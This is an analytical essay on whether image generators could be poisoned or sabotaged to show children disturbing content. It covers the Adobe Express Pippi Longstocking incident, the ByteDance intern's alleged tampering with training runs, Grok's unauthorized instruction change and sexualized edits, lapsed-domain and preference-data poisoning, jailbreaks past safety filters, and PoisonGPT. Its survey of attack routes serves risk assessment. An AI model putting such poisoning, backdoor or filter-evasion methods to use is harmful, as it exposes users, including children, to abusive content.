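In December 2025, a fourth grader in Los Angeles used a school app to make a picture of Pippi Longstocking, the children's book heroine with red braids, and got pictures of women in lingerie and bikinis. Nobody has reported an attacker, and an accident is more likely. But if someone had poisoned the app, the girl and her parents would have seen much the same thing.

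### The homework

The girl's class at Delevan Drive Elementary School had to write a book report and then either draw a cover or make one with AI. According to CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school*, published in February 2026, her teacher provided Adobe Express for Education, a graphic design program. The girl described Pippi Longstocking without naming her, typing "long stockings a red headed girl with braids sticking straight out". Her father, Jody Hughes, contacted other parents, who got similar results on their children's school laptops.

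The accounts differ slightly. *California Kids Served X-Rated Images From Supposedly Safe AI Tool*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, describes three pictures of a woman in a short, tight skirt and long black stockings, and one of her in what looked like black lingerie. The article doesn't mention bikinis, which may have appeared when other parents tried the prompt. "X-rated" is an exaggeration, judging by the article's own description, but the pictures were plainly wrong for a nine-year-old's homework.

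In August 2024, Adobe promised schools "AI that's designed to be safe for the classroom", with filters on both the prompts and the pictures (Adobe, 2024). On a help page updated two months before the incident, Adobe made similar claims and said that image generation was on by default for all school students and teachers, although administrators could turn it off. The district's own policy allowed AI tools only from the age of 13, under supervision and after a lesson on "digital citizenship", according to Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. The girl was about four years below the minimum age when she was invited to use the tool for her homework.

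Charlie Miller, Adobe's vice president of education, told CalMatters that the company rolled out changes within 24 hours of hearing about the problem. Miller didn't answer questions about how Adobe had vetted the tool, and the company doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the pictures appeared.

The school district said that the pictures didn't meet its standards and that it was working with Adobe. It later told The New York Times that it had reviewed how classes used the tool and worked with the company on "strengthening content controls" (reprinted in The Star as *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks*, 2026). In September 2026 the district blocked generative AI on its devices for an estimated 378,000 students. It isn't clear how much the Pippi pictures influenced that decision. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that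 senior administrators made it on their own authority, in the spirit of a June vote to limit screen time, and that it surprised members of the school board.

The California Department of Education published its new *Guidance for the Safe and Effective Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) a few weeks after the incident, but had been working on it for months. Schools don't have to follow it. The guidance suggests eight questions for districts choosing AI tools, on subjects such as privacy, teaching standards and mental health, but none directly addresses what a tool produces when a child types something ordinary. Tony Thurmond, the state superintendent, later announced a template for local rules, also optional, in *Release of Model Policy* (2026).

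### Why an accident is more likely

The girl had asked for long stockings, and the pictures included them. Adobe says it trained the first version of Firefly, the model family behind the app, mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of pictures for sale. If many stock pictures with "stockings" in the caption show women modeling underwear, accurate captions could have taught the model to associate the word with underwear. Nobody outside Adobe has been able to check this, but it would explain the result without an attacker.

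Amy Eguchi, who teaches computer science education at the University of California, San Diego, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the prompt was probably too vague because it likely didn't mention a picture book for fourth graders. A parent identified as Julie objected that this blames a nine-year-old for a simple and innocent description. The wording may explain the pictures without making the child responsible for them.

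The AI Incident Database's *Adobe* page lists an earlier case from January 2024, in which the Australian broadcaster Nine Network used a Photoshop AI tool to resize a photo of the lawmaker Georgie Purcell and got an inappropriately altered image. Express for Education reaches millions of students and teachers, so even a very rare failure will eventually happen to some child.

The other parents' tests show that the first result wasn't a fluke, which makes the complaint more credible. They aren't evidence against an accident, though, because a model reproduces an accidental association just as reliably as one that somebody planted.

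### What parents would see if it were an attack

In Los Angeles, a child typed an innocent description of a popular character into the app, got pictures of sexualized women and told a parent. Other parents tried the same words and got similar results. The company changed something within a day and said little about the cause. There was apparently no attack, but the same things would have happened if somebody had corrupted the app to return such pictures for descriptions of the character.

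The difference between an accident and an attack would be in the training pictures and the model's weights, which parents cannot inspect. Parents also had very little time to run their own tests, because once Adobe changed the app, typing the same prompt no longer tested the software the girl had used. Retraining a large model usually takes longer than 24 hours, so Adobe probably adjusted its filters or the way the app handles prompts. That would be a sensible response to either an accident or an attack, so the quick fix does little to show which it was.

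*Inappropriate Adobe Express AI Image Output* (2026), a post on a blog about technology in Welsh schools, describes a conversation with a primary school's digital lead. They worried about what the same app might make from innocent prompts, but were afraid to test it properly in case Adobe flagged or locked the account.

### What evidence would settle it

Training records would be the best place to start. If the cause was an accident, Adobe should find many accurately captioned pictures of women in stockings, from unconnected contributors. A crude attack would leave pictures with false captions, perhaps from a handful of accounts or from one short period. A subtler attack like Nightshade would leave normal-looking pictures with correct captions, so investigators would need software that detects hidden changes. If someone tampered with the finished model, the training pictures might contain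 no evidence of it. Investigators would have to check who had access to the weights and compare the model file with an earlier copy.

A tester could also change the girl's prompt one word at a time, replacing "stockings" with "socks" or leaving out the braids, to see which prompts cause the problem. If it came from an ordinary association with "stockings", it should also appear in prompts that use the word but have nothing to do with Pippi, and disappear when the tester removes the word. If an attacker had targeted descriptions of Pippi, the problem should be worst for those and weaker for less similar prompts, as it was in the laboratory tests with hateful memes. This test can't prove much alone, because an attacker could have corrupted the word "stockings". A completely unrelated picture, such as a corpse in response to "a birthday cake", would be far more suspicious.

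Many apps use a model from another company, so investigators could run the same prompts on the supplier's unmodified version. They would have to switch off the filters on both, or they might only learn which company filters more strictly. If only the app's version produced sexualised pictures, its fine-tuning would be the likely cause, but if both did, the problem probably came from the supplier. Adobe makes its own model, so it would have to compare versions from before and after each update. If the failure began with one update, Adobe would at least know which new data and which employees' work to examine.

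Even all three kinds of evidence together might not prove intent. A careless employee can add badly labeled pictures, and the result may look like sabotage. To prove intent, investigators would probably need a confession, messages between the people involved, or pictures clearly altered to mislead a model. Companies have little reason to publish any of this, so the small number of known attacks is harder to interpret.

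### How an attacker could get in

Most makers of children's apps buy access to a general image model from a larger company and add filters, instructions and a friendlier design. Adobe announced in 2024 that its image generator, Firefly, was available inside MagicSchool, another company's platform for teachers and students. Book Creator, an app for making digital books, also offers Adobe's generator, according to its *Adobe app FAQs*. Adobe says its own school product has the same creative tools as the commercial version, with added features for student safety and privacy.

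An attacker could therefore target either the supplier or the smaller company. To target the supplier, an outsider would have to get poisoned pictures into the training data. Adobe Stock accepts pictures from outside contributors, and some have been misleading, such as the realistic AI-made pictures of wars and protests described in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 613*. That incident isn't evidence that Adobe trained a model on the pictures or that anyone wanted it to. Students can't corrupt the model by using it, as people tried to do with Tay, because Adobe excludes their projects from its training data.

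Poison at the supplier would also reach far more adults than children. Designers and advertisers use the same family of models, and some would probably complain before many children saw a disturbing picture. The attacker could choose prompts that children are especially likely to type, but parents, teachers and illustrators use those too.

A smaller company might be easier to get into, but if it only adds filters and instructions to somebody else's model, it has no weights of its own to poison. If it fine-tunes a model, an employee, a contractor or a dishonest supplier of training pictures could interfere, and a small staff might be slow to notice.

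Schools don't always know much about these companies. In 2023 the Los Angeles district approved a $6.2 million deal with a little-known startup for a student chatbot called Ed. The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024) describes how the superintendent launched it the following March, promising a personalized education "at a level never before seen in this district". The district withdrew it within months, and federal prosecutors later charged the startup's founder with defrauding investors. As far as is known, nobody tampered with the chatbot, but a district that misjudged its supplier this badly would probably struggle to spot a corrupted model.

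Someone who broke into a small company's systems could send people a disturbing picture directly, without tampering with the model. In September 2022, an attacker used the school messaging app Seesaw to send people links to an explicit and notorious internet meme. K-12 Dive reports that the app had 10 million users and that the links went to parents and educators. The Hill's *School messaging app Seesaw responds to NSFW photo sent to parents* reports that the company suspected someone had logged in to individual accounts with stolen passwords, which wouldn't require breaking into Seesaw's own systems. Teachers in at least seven states said the picture was circulating at their schools. The motive is unknown.

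### People who enjoy upsetting a class

When schools moved online in 2020, strangers and students began breaking into video lessons, which became known as zoombombing. In one Massachusetts high school class, an intruder yelled a profanity and then the teacher's home address. In a meeting at another school in the state, somebody showed swastika tattoos on camera, according to WBZ NewsRadio's *FBI Warns OF 'Zoom-Bombing' After Hackers Interrupt Mass. Online Classes*. By the end of the year, schools and families had also complained about intruders showing pornographic and violent images, according to the FBI's *Transition to Distance Learning Creates Opportunities for Cyber Actors to Disrupt Instruction*.

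These cases show that some people will put disturbing pictures in front of a class when it is easy, and suggest that the appeal is seeing the reaction and telling others about it. In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) found 123 4chan threads and 95 tweets from the first seven months of 2020 that invited others to disrupt online meetings. Most targeted online lectures (74% of the threads and 59% of the tweets). Almost all concerned a meeting already in progress (93% and 98%), so people who joined could see the teacher's reaction within minutes and report back to the thread.

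Someone who poisoned a drawing app would face the same long wait that probably puts trolls off poisoning in general, and couldn't watch the child's reaction. News coverage might provide some satisfaction, since the Pippi pictures reached national newspapers. Someone who enjoys the thought of frightening children might not need to see their reaction. Such an attacker is hard to rule out, because they would have no reason to announce the attack, but neither the intrusions nor the Seesaw incident required that sort of patience.

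The intruders also had unusually good access. People with a legitimate place in the meeting wrote 70% of the calls on 4chan and 82% of those on Twitter, and many were high school or college students who wanted strangers to disrupt their own class. The study left out intruders who acted alone, so strangers may account for a larger share of all intrusions than in these figures. Still, a bored student who can share a meeting link in seconds has no comparable way into Adobe's training data, and could much more easily find a nasty picture online and show it to a classmate.

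### People who want money

The largest known case of disturbing material aimed at small children probably had a commercial motive. In 2017, people began using the name Elsagate for YouTube videos that put characters such as Elsa from *Frozen*, Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse into violent or sexual situations. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) found that many of these videos had innocent-looking thumbnails and titles like those of ordinary cartoons. The team describes the uploaders as "potentially profit-driven" and thinks they copied suitable videos so that YouTube would recommend theirs to toddlers.

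The videos were rare among children's material, but toddlers could reach them through YouTube's recommendations. The team's software classed 1.1% of the 233,337 videos connected with Elsagate as inappropriate for toddlers, and 0.5% of 154,957 other children's videos. The software was right only 84.3% of the time, so these shares are rough. In a simulation, a toddler who started from a suitable search result and clicked on recommended videos had a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate one within ten clicks. The disturbing videos that people had checked by hand had been online for an average of 942 days, and YouTube had removed only about a fifth of them.

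Money explains the videos well, since channels can earn advertising revenue from views and toddlers watch a lot of videos. But nobody pays an attacker when a drawing app produces a horrible picture, so money doesn't explain poisoning.

*Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019), a paper about software for detecting Elsagate videos, claims that the videos accustom children to sexual content so that pedophiles can groom them more easily. It gives no evidence about who made the videos. Some uploaders may have had this motive, but profit is enough to explain the pattern. Grooming also depends on contact with the child, which a corrupted image generator doesn't provide.

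Extortionists are a more plausible threat, since a company that sells to schools might pay to avoid a scandal. But they would have to prove that they had corrupted the model, and the company could then return to an earlier version instead of paying. Stolen data is better suited to extortion, because the victim can't undo the theft. Kramer threatened to publish the Disney files he had stolen, but he did not tamper with the pictures. None of the reports on Seesaw, the online lessons or the Pippi pictures mentions a demand for money.

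### Critics of AI in schools

Critics had the most to gain from the Pippi pictures. Schools Beyond Screens, a parents' group, already wanted less technology in Los Angeles classrooms, and within days told the school board it opposed further use of the Adobe software. The Welsh blog post traces the story to an Instagram account and raises the possibility that the parents behind it had a quarrel with the district.

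That is a fair reason to check the story, but the evidence supports it. Several parents got similar pictures, the district said the pictures didn't meet its standards, and Adobe changed the product. There is no sign that any critic tampered with the app. A critic wouldn't need to, because anyone who tries enough innocent prompts on an image generator will probably find one that produces a disturbing picture. An activist caught exposing children to sexual pictures would also lose the support of nearly every parent.

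These groups have campaigned in public. Schools Beyond Screens started a petition, signed by more than 1,000 people, for an audit of the district's technology contracts, and worked with a board member on limits to screen time. Fairplay, a national nonprofit, is campaigning for a five-year ban on generative AI products in schools. Parents from Schools Beyond Screens came to the September meeting to demand a moratorium, but officials revealed there that they had blocked AI for students, and the parents had to rewrite their speeches to say thank you.

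## Sabotage of a commercial service: the ByteDance intern and what an outsider would need

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu for interfering with the training of other people's models. Some early reports described the target as a language model. Former colleagues say the target was first an image generator and later a video generator. This is probably the best-known sabotage of an image generator by an insider, but nobody says that Tian tried to make it produce anything shocking.

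### Three accounts and a rumor

The story came out through Chinese social media in October 2024. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, describes posts claiming that an intern had planted something like a virus in ByteDance's training system and caused up to $10 million in damage. The article's headline gives the $10 million as fact. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called claims of 8,000 affected processors and tens of millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated". According to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project in its commercial technology team. ByteDance also said none of its products were affected.

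In November an internal notice attributed the sabotage to Tian's unhappiness with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, as the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* reports.

Tian gave his own version at length on a podcast in October 2026, days after news broke that investors had put almost $30 million into his new company. Within 13 hours, a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters appeared online that named former colleagues as witnesses. A Chinese technology article, 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), compares the versions.

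| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | One team's research project | One other intern's programs | LlamaGen (pictures), then Goku (video) |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or froze the other intern's | Changes to shared training software and to a model's weights |
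| Motive | Anger over the sharing of resources | Stopping an intern who took computing power from others | His own project was short of computing power |

All three agree that Tian deliberately interfered with somebody's training runs, but they disagree about the scale and his motive. The colleagues' account is the most detailed and includes what they say is his code. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) looked into three of the witnesses and found that all had been ByteDance interns and two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. They were in a position to know what happened, but they also had reason to be angry, and no court has ruled on most of what they allege.

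Tian's account has also changed. 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a hostile but detailed article, describes a 2024 screenshot in which he apparently said that someone else had altered the code and framed him. On the podcast he said he had never denied what he did. ByteDance insiders told 申妈的朋友圈 (*被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 2026) that he repeatedly blamed another intern and went to the police about the rumors. He admits going to the police, but says he wanted them to find out who wrote the posts.

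The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, one-sixteenth of the company's claim, and rejected its demand for an apology. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that he also had to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan already consists of his wages and some of the company's legal costs, so the total is unclear. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

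### The target made pictures

ByteDance's notice didn't name the project, which may explain the confusion about what kind of model was involved. In a Reuters story, Mo and Goh described an attack on the infrastructure for training a large language model, but Tian's own work was on images. A paper he co-wrote about a new way to generate images won a major prize while the lawsuit was under way (Xu, 2024, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*).

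The colleagues say the trouble began in March 2024 with LlamaGen, a text-to-image model that wouldn't learn properly. It relied on a text encoder whose output Tian supplied. According to the statement, Tian had mixed random noise into the encoder's weights and disguised the change. The problem disappeared when the team downloaded a clean copy from Hugging Face, and nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

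If this is true, it was clearly model tampering, and it shows how hard the damage is to recognize, even for experts who use the model every day. The tampering made the model learn badly, but random noise can't teach a model to answer "a photo of a cat" with a hateful meme, because that requires examples of the meme.

Goku's training was disrupted for longer. At first it broke down every day or two, and later it could hardly run for two or three hours. For the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. The statement says that Tian sat in on the troubleshooting meetings and changed his code based on what his colleagues planned to check next. On July 30 they found altered code on a machine that only its owner and Tian had logged into. Tian told his manager that he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found suspicious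 scripts in Tian's personal folder.

### Why an aggrieved insider might stay quiet

Hershkovitz predicts in the memorandum that insiders with a grievance will do conspicuous damage, which would make them good candidates for planting disturbing pictures. Tian had a grievance by every account, including his own, but his colleagues describe months of damage that looked like faulty hardware or bad luck.

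The difference may be that Tian still worked there. According to the statement, his own image project and Goku started with about the same number of processors, and in June ByteDance began to favor Goku. Someone who wanted those processors back would benefit if Goku looked unreliable, but would risk being caught if managers started looking for a culprit. They would have started looking almost immediately if a video model had suddenly produced mutilated bodies.

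Competition for processors explains the LlamaGen episode less well, since that project used fewer than 100. But LlamaGen took the same general approach to image generation as Tian's work. If the colleagues are right, this is the closest thing on record to one developer sabotaging a rival's image generator, although both worked for the same company.

IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports a much more conspicuous act by another insider, an engineer surnamed Wang who worked for a Beijing company's AI drama department. In September 2024 Wang logged into a group of servers that the department no longer had permission to use, and couldn't find its folder there. Wang then entered a command to delete everything in the games department's folder and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before staff stopped it, and affected about 89 terabytes, including models that turn text into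 3D objects. The report gives no motive, and the damage hurt the company without showing the public anything.

Wang went to prison for five years and ten months. Tian lost his internship and, he says, an offer from another AI company, but investors now value his own company at $200 million. An insider can't know in advance which outcome to expect. Sabotage that showed customers sexual or violent pictures would probably bring a harsher response than Tian's did, because the company couldn't describe it as trouble in one research project.

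An employee who is about to leave has less reason to stay quiet and may want the company to suffer in public. That makes them a better suspect for disturbing pictures than someone in Tian's position, though they still wouldn't need to poison a model to produce the pictures.

### Changing the instructions instead

The former colleagues also make an allegation that is closer to a corrupted image generator than anything else in the case. Tian had put a text-to-image model on an internal chat server, where colleagues tried it every day. After his dismissal, they say, they discovered that it was really PixArt, an open-weight model, and that the software silently added the word "City" to the start of every prompt. They think he did this to hide how closely its pictures matched PixArt's. Testers had never worked out why the outlines of buildings kept appearing in the background. Neither Tian nor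 ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 reported them.

On this account, the model itself was sound, but one word added to people's ordinary prompts gave them results they hadn't asked for and couldn't explain. Many commercial image services also rewrite or add to their customers' prompts, usually to improve the picture, and whoever controls that step can change what every customer sees.

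Something similar happened in public with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that somebody had bypassed its usual review and made an unauthorized change to the instructions Grok receives before each conversation. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review and have staff monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

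The company didn't name the person, and its own statement is the main evidence that nobody in charge had approved the change. Whether or not anyone had, a few sentences of text were enough to alter a product used by millions of people.

For an insider who wants a public scandal, this method is better than poisoning in nearly every respect. It works within minutes, on a day the insider chooses, and nothing has to survive months of training and testing. But the company can reverse it just as fast and may identify the insider from a record of changes. Poisoning would suit an insider who wants the failure to appear after they have left, or to look like an ordinary fault in the model. A dishonest contractor hired for fine-tuning could choose poisoning for the same reasons.

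### What an outsider would need

An outsider has no such access and would probably have to start with the training data. Public lists of training pictures include links to web domains that have since lapsed. Carlini and colleagues calculated that buying $60 worth of these domains would have given someone control of 0.01% of the pictures in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures.

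They also looked for signs that someone had already done it, by searching for domains that had changed owners and whose pictures had changed since the list came out. They found no evidence of an attack, even though the weakness had existed for years and was easy to exploit. This is one of the few direct searches for real poisoning of this kind, so the result deserves some weight. But it can't rule out poisoners who used other methods, such as posting altered pictures on sites they had always owned.

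Controlling 40,000 pictures also gives a buyer less influence over a particular prompt than it might seem. If 0.1% of captions mention a dog, as in the collection measured in the Nightshade paper, about 40 of the buyer's pictures would have "dog" in the caption, out of some 400,000 in the whole collection. The buyer would need 8,000 to reach the paper's figure of 2%. A buyer could improve the odds by choosing domains with many dog pictures. If the developer replaces the old captions with machine-written ones, the buyer is no longer limited by the captions on the list, but the pictures then have to fool the captioning model. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that $60 is the price of getting some poison into the data and is a poor guide to the price of corrupting a particular prompt.

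The outsider also depends on the developer using that list, LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. Carlini and colleagues recommended that publishers of such lists include a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. This blocks the attack, but it also excludes pictures that a website has merely resized.

An October 2025 study found that about 250 documents can plant a hidden behavior in language models, but the finding doesn't transfer directly to sabotaging an image service. In the study, a rare phrase made the models write gibberish, and hardly any clean training data contained that phrase. Someone who wants to embarrass an image service needs ordinary prompts, such as "birthday cake", to produce disturbing pictures, and clean pictures of birthday cakes are very common. An image model might well learn a rare trigger from equally few examples,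 but customers would see the disturbing pictures only if they typed the trigger.

An outsider could also tamper with human ratings. Many developers adjust a finished image model with a second model that has learned which of two pictures people prefer. In experiments described in *BadReward*, a 2025 paper, researchers corrupted a small share of those preferences with natural-looking examples and steered image models toward violent or biased pictures for chosen subjects. Some rating data is open to outsiders, since one popular public collection, Pick-a-Pic, came from website visitors who chose between generated pictures. A company that pays its own raters is harder to reach, unless the attacker gets hired as a rater.

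An outsider with ordinary criminal skills might do better to steal an employee's password and change the service's instructions. That would let them use the insider's quick method without putting their own name on record.

### How much damage a scandal does

How much a saboteur would gain depends on how much disturbing pictures harm a company, and xAI's experience is a good test. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok in large numbers to edit photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

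Grok made the pictures at users' request, without any sabotage, so the victims were mostly the people in the photographs. xAI still faced serious consequences. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X first limited the feature to paying customers and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

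Investors seemed much less worried. On January 6, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. In early February, SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Musk was on both sides of that deal, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. The full cost of investigations and lawsuits can also take years to emerge. Even so, the flood of sexual pictures had not finished off xAI by then, as a competitor might have hoped it would.

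Poisoning would probably do less damage than xAI's feature did, because a company that finds a corrupted prompt can block it the same day and tell the public it was attacked. xAI had no attacker to blame and was slow to restrict the feature.

Betting against a company's shares could earn a saboteur more money, but less reliably. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically false pictures, including Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $90 billion in market value the following Monday, and someone who had bet on the fall could have made a lot of money. However, other news also affected the price, and the shares recovered within about a month. An outside poisoner couldn't plan such a bet, because nobody outside the company knows when a new model will come out or whether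 the poison will work. An insider could choose the day, but financial regulators look for large bets made just before a scandal.

### Why a rival has better options

There seems to be no documented case of a company corrupting a competitor's image generator for any purpose, though a careful company would leave no public record of doing so. The known cases of insiders helping a rival look like theft rather than sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports the conviction of Linwei Ding, who copied thousands of internal Google documents. An employee willing to break the law for a competitor can hand over designs that took years to develop, which would be more useful to the competitor than making an image generator produce gore.

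Sabotage also brings a poor return for the company that pays for it. The company takes all of the legal risk, but customers who leave one large image service will spread out among several others. A scandal can also hurt the whole industry, since lawmakers tend to respond with rules for every image generator. During the Grok affair, the British government moved to ban tools made for undressing people in pictures, whoever sells them.

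A rival that trains its own models probably collects pictures from the same web, so if it poisoned public data, it would also have to filter the poison out of its own training data. To do that reliably, it would need a list of the poisoned pictures, and any employee who found the list could take it to the police or a newspaper.

The easiest substitute for sabotage is to publish the competitor's real failures. If harmless prompts go wrong about 1% of the time, as Friedrich and colleagues measured on one model, a few employees entering such prompts for a week should find plenty of examples. The company can release them as a safety comparison and look responsible. It might not have to do the testing itself. During the Gemini affair, Musk, who already owned xAI, posted repeatedly about pictures that other people had found. Publishing real failures is also safer than faking a screenshot, which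 the competitor could expose by checking its own records.

A competitor has a somewhat stronger motive for sabotage when two small companies are bidding for one contract. Suppose a school district is choosing between two drawing apps and tries each for a month. One horrible picture during the trial could lose a company the contract, and its only rival would get all of the benefit. But the rival could not plant the picture in time without bribing somebody at the other company, who could later confess or ask for more money. It would be easier to send the district ten bad pictures that the other app really made, which would take an afternoon.

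## What the records of real incidents contain

Searches of three public databases of AI incidents find no documented case of anyone outside research poisoning an image generator to show people disturbing content. They do find real manipulation of the data that AI systems use, but nearly all of it involves text, and the people behind it mostly wanted readers to believe or buy something.

### Three databases

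The AI Incident Database collects news reports and groups them by event. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically and uses AI to summarize them. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, publishes ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) marks each of its case studies as an incident or an exercise. In a sample of 40 from the July 2026 version (the 16 oldest and 24 recent ones), 12 are incidents and 28 are exercises. Six of the 40 have "poison" in their titles, but four involve hostile instructions or code hidden in tools and files that AI systems use, without changing any model's training. The other two are Tay and a 2020 case at VirusTotal, a service where people share and scan suspicious files. Someone sent it many altered copies of one piece of ransomware, some of which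 couldn't run but still counted as the same ransomware. Nobody knows who did it, and the entry doesn't show that any company's malware detector got worse.

PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry on that technique, lists only one more case, the research on buying lapsed web domains. MITRE still rates training-data poisoning as "realized", its highest level of evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "realized" as used in a real incident, "demonstrated" as effective in an exercise on a realistic system, and "feasible" as shown to work in research. The "realized" rating covers every kind of AI system and depends on Tay and VirusTotal. On the same scale, making an image generator answer harmless prompts with disturbing pictures would probably be only "feasible". Hiding a logo in a Civitai add-on might count as "demonstrated".

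The word "incident" is also used loosely. One of the 12 is a security lapse that outside researchers discovered at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. MITRE warns that a criminal with the same access could have corrupted the model, but doesn't report that anyone did.

Only one incident in the sample involves disturbing pictures, and it came from a jailbreaking business. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. It built tools that let other people make sexual images of celebrities there, so everyone who received those pictures had asked for them.

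Web searches in early December 2026, using queries such as '"data poisoning" image generator incident', found eight relevant entries in the OECD's monitor, four of them about image generators. The table sorts the main results from all three databases, along with claims from Hershkovitz's memorandum.

| | Image generators and their training data | Other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | Storm-2139's jailbreaks (no poisoning) | Tay, VirusTotal, Russian propaganda aimed at chatbots, product recommendations planted in China, a fake story about Donald Trump's death |
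| Demonstrations | Jailbreaks by university researchers, the research on lapsed domains | PoisonGPT, the warfarin study, a journalist's article about hot dogs |
| Faults with no known attacker | Abuse images in a training set, violent pictures from a Microsoft tool | |
| Unproven claims | Damage by artists to Midjourney and DALL-E | Hidden behavior planted in Chinese language models, poisoning by state-aligned contractors |

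Two of the four OECD entries on image generators concern Nightshade. In October 2023, OECD's *Nightshade Tool Poisons AI Image Generators to Protect Artists' Work* (2023) classed the tool as a hazard because no harm had occurred. Two months later, OECD's *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023) stated as fact that this sabotage causes Midjourney and DALL-E to produce wrong or nonsensical pictures. There still seems to be no public evidence of that. A third entry, OECD's *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023), describes how a Johns Hopkins University team got past safety filters by rewording prompts.

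The fourth record is more serious. OECD's *AI Image Generators Trained on Datasets Containing Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2023) reports that thousands of abuse images were found in LAION-5B, a collection used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The collection's publishers withdrew it. Nobody has reported that an attacker planted the images. Careless scraping is enough to explain them, because a program that collects billions of pictures from the web will pick up illegal ones. Terrible material in a training set is therefore not good evidence of poisoning.

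The AI Incident Database's *Incident 621* concerns violent pictures of minorities and public figures that Microsoft's image tool allegedly made. The incident's description doesn't mention poisoning.

These searches find no cases of poisoned image generators, but that is not a full count. An entry might describe such a case in words other than the search terms, or record it as an unexplained fault.

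### The memorandum's four "real-world" cases

Hershkovitz writes in the INSS memorandum that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four "real-world" case studies. The memorandum's own descriptions show that two of them were research.

The first of these concerns Wikipedia and LAION. Hershkovitz introduces it as the work of "technically sophisticated adversaries", but then names them as researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich. The LAION part is the work on lapsed domains by Carlini and colleagues. The Wikipedia part concerns the copies of itself that Wikipedia publishes on a predictable schedule, which AI developers use for training. An attacker who edits an article just before the copying starts can get a falsehood into the copy, where it stays after editors have corrected the live page. The researchers estimated that someone could poison at least 6.5%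 of the English Wikipedia's articles this way, but the estimate doesn't mean that anyone had done so.

The other research case is a 2018 study of warfarin, a blood thinner for which a wrong dose can cause fatal bleeding or clots. Jagielski and colleagues trained simple models on a research dataset of patients to predict the right dose, and added examples designed to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The attack changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%, and for 10% of patients by 358.89%. The corrupted models existed only in the study, which Hershkovitz calls a "controlled research study", but the executive summary doesn't mention this.

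The remaining two are the attack on Tay, which was real but may not have involved much learning, and the Pravda network, a Russian propaganda operation. None of the four involves a poisoned image generator that anyone outside research used.

Some of the memorandum's shorter claims have weaker support. It says that "several recent poisoning incidents" involving public model collections have been traced to contractors working for states and for private customers. Judging by their titles, the sources in the footnote are technical papers, research surveys and a law article, none of them about a specific incident. For the claim that criminals now sell poisoning as a service, the sources include a blog article about the business model. Both claims might still be true, but they fall well short of documented cases.

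### PoisonGPT

Wu and colleagues cite a tampered language model as a real-world incident. The model is apparently PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security made in 2023 to draw attention to the problem.

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model, so that it named a Soviet cosmonaut as the first person on the moon but worked normally on other subjects. They uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to PromptRiskDB, the two versions differed in accuracy by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a standard test.

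The company called its article "purely educational". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the download page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research. The page did not reveal that the model had been altered to give false information. Hugging Face disabled it after the company explained what it had done.

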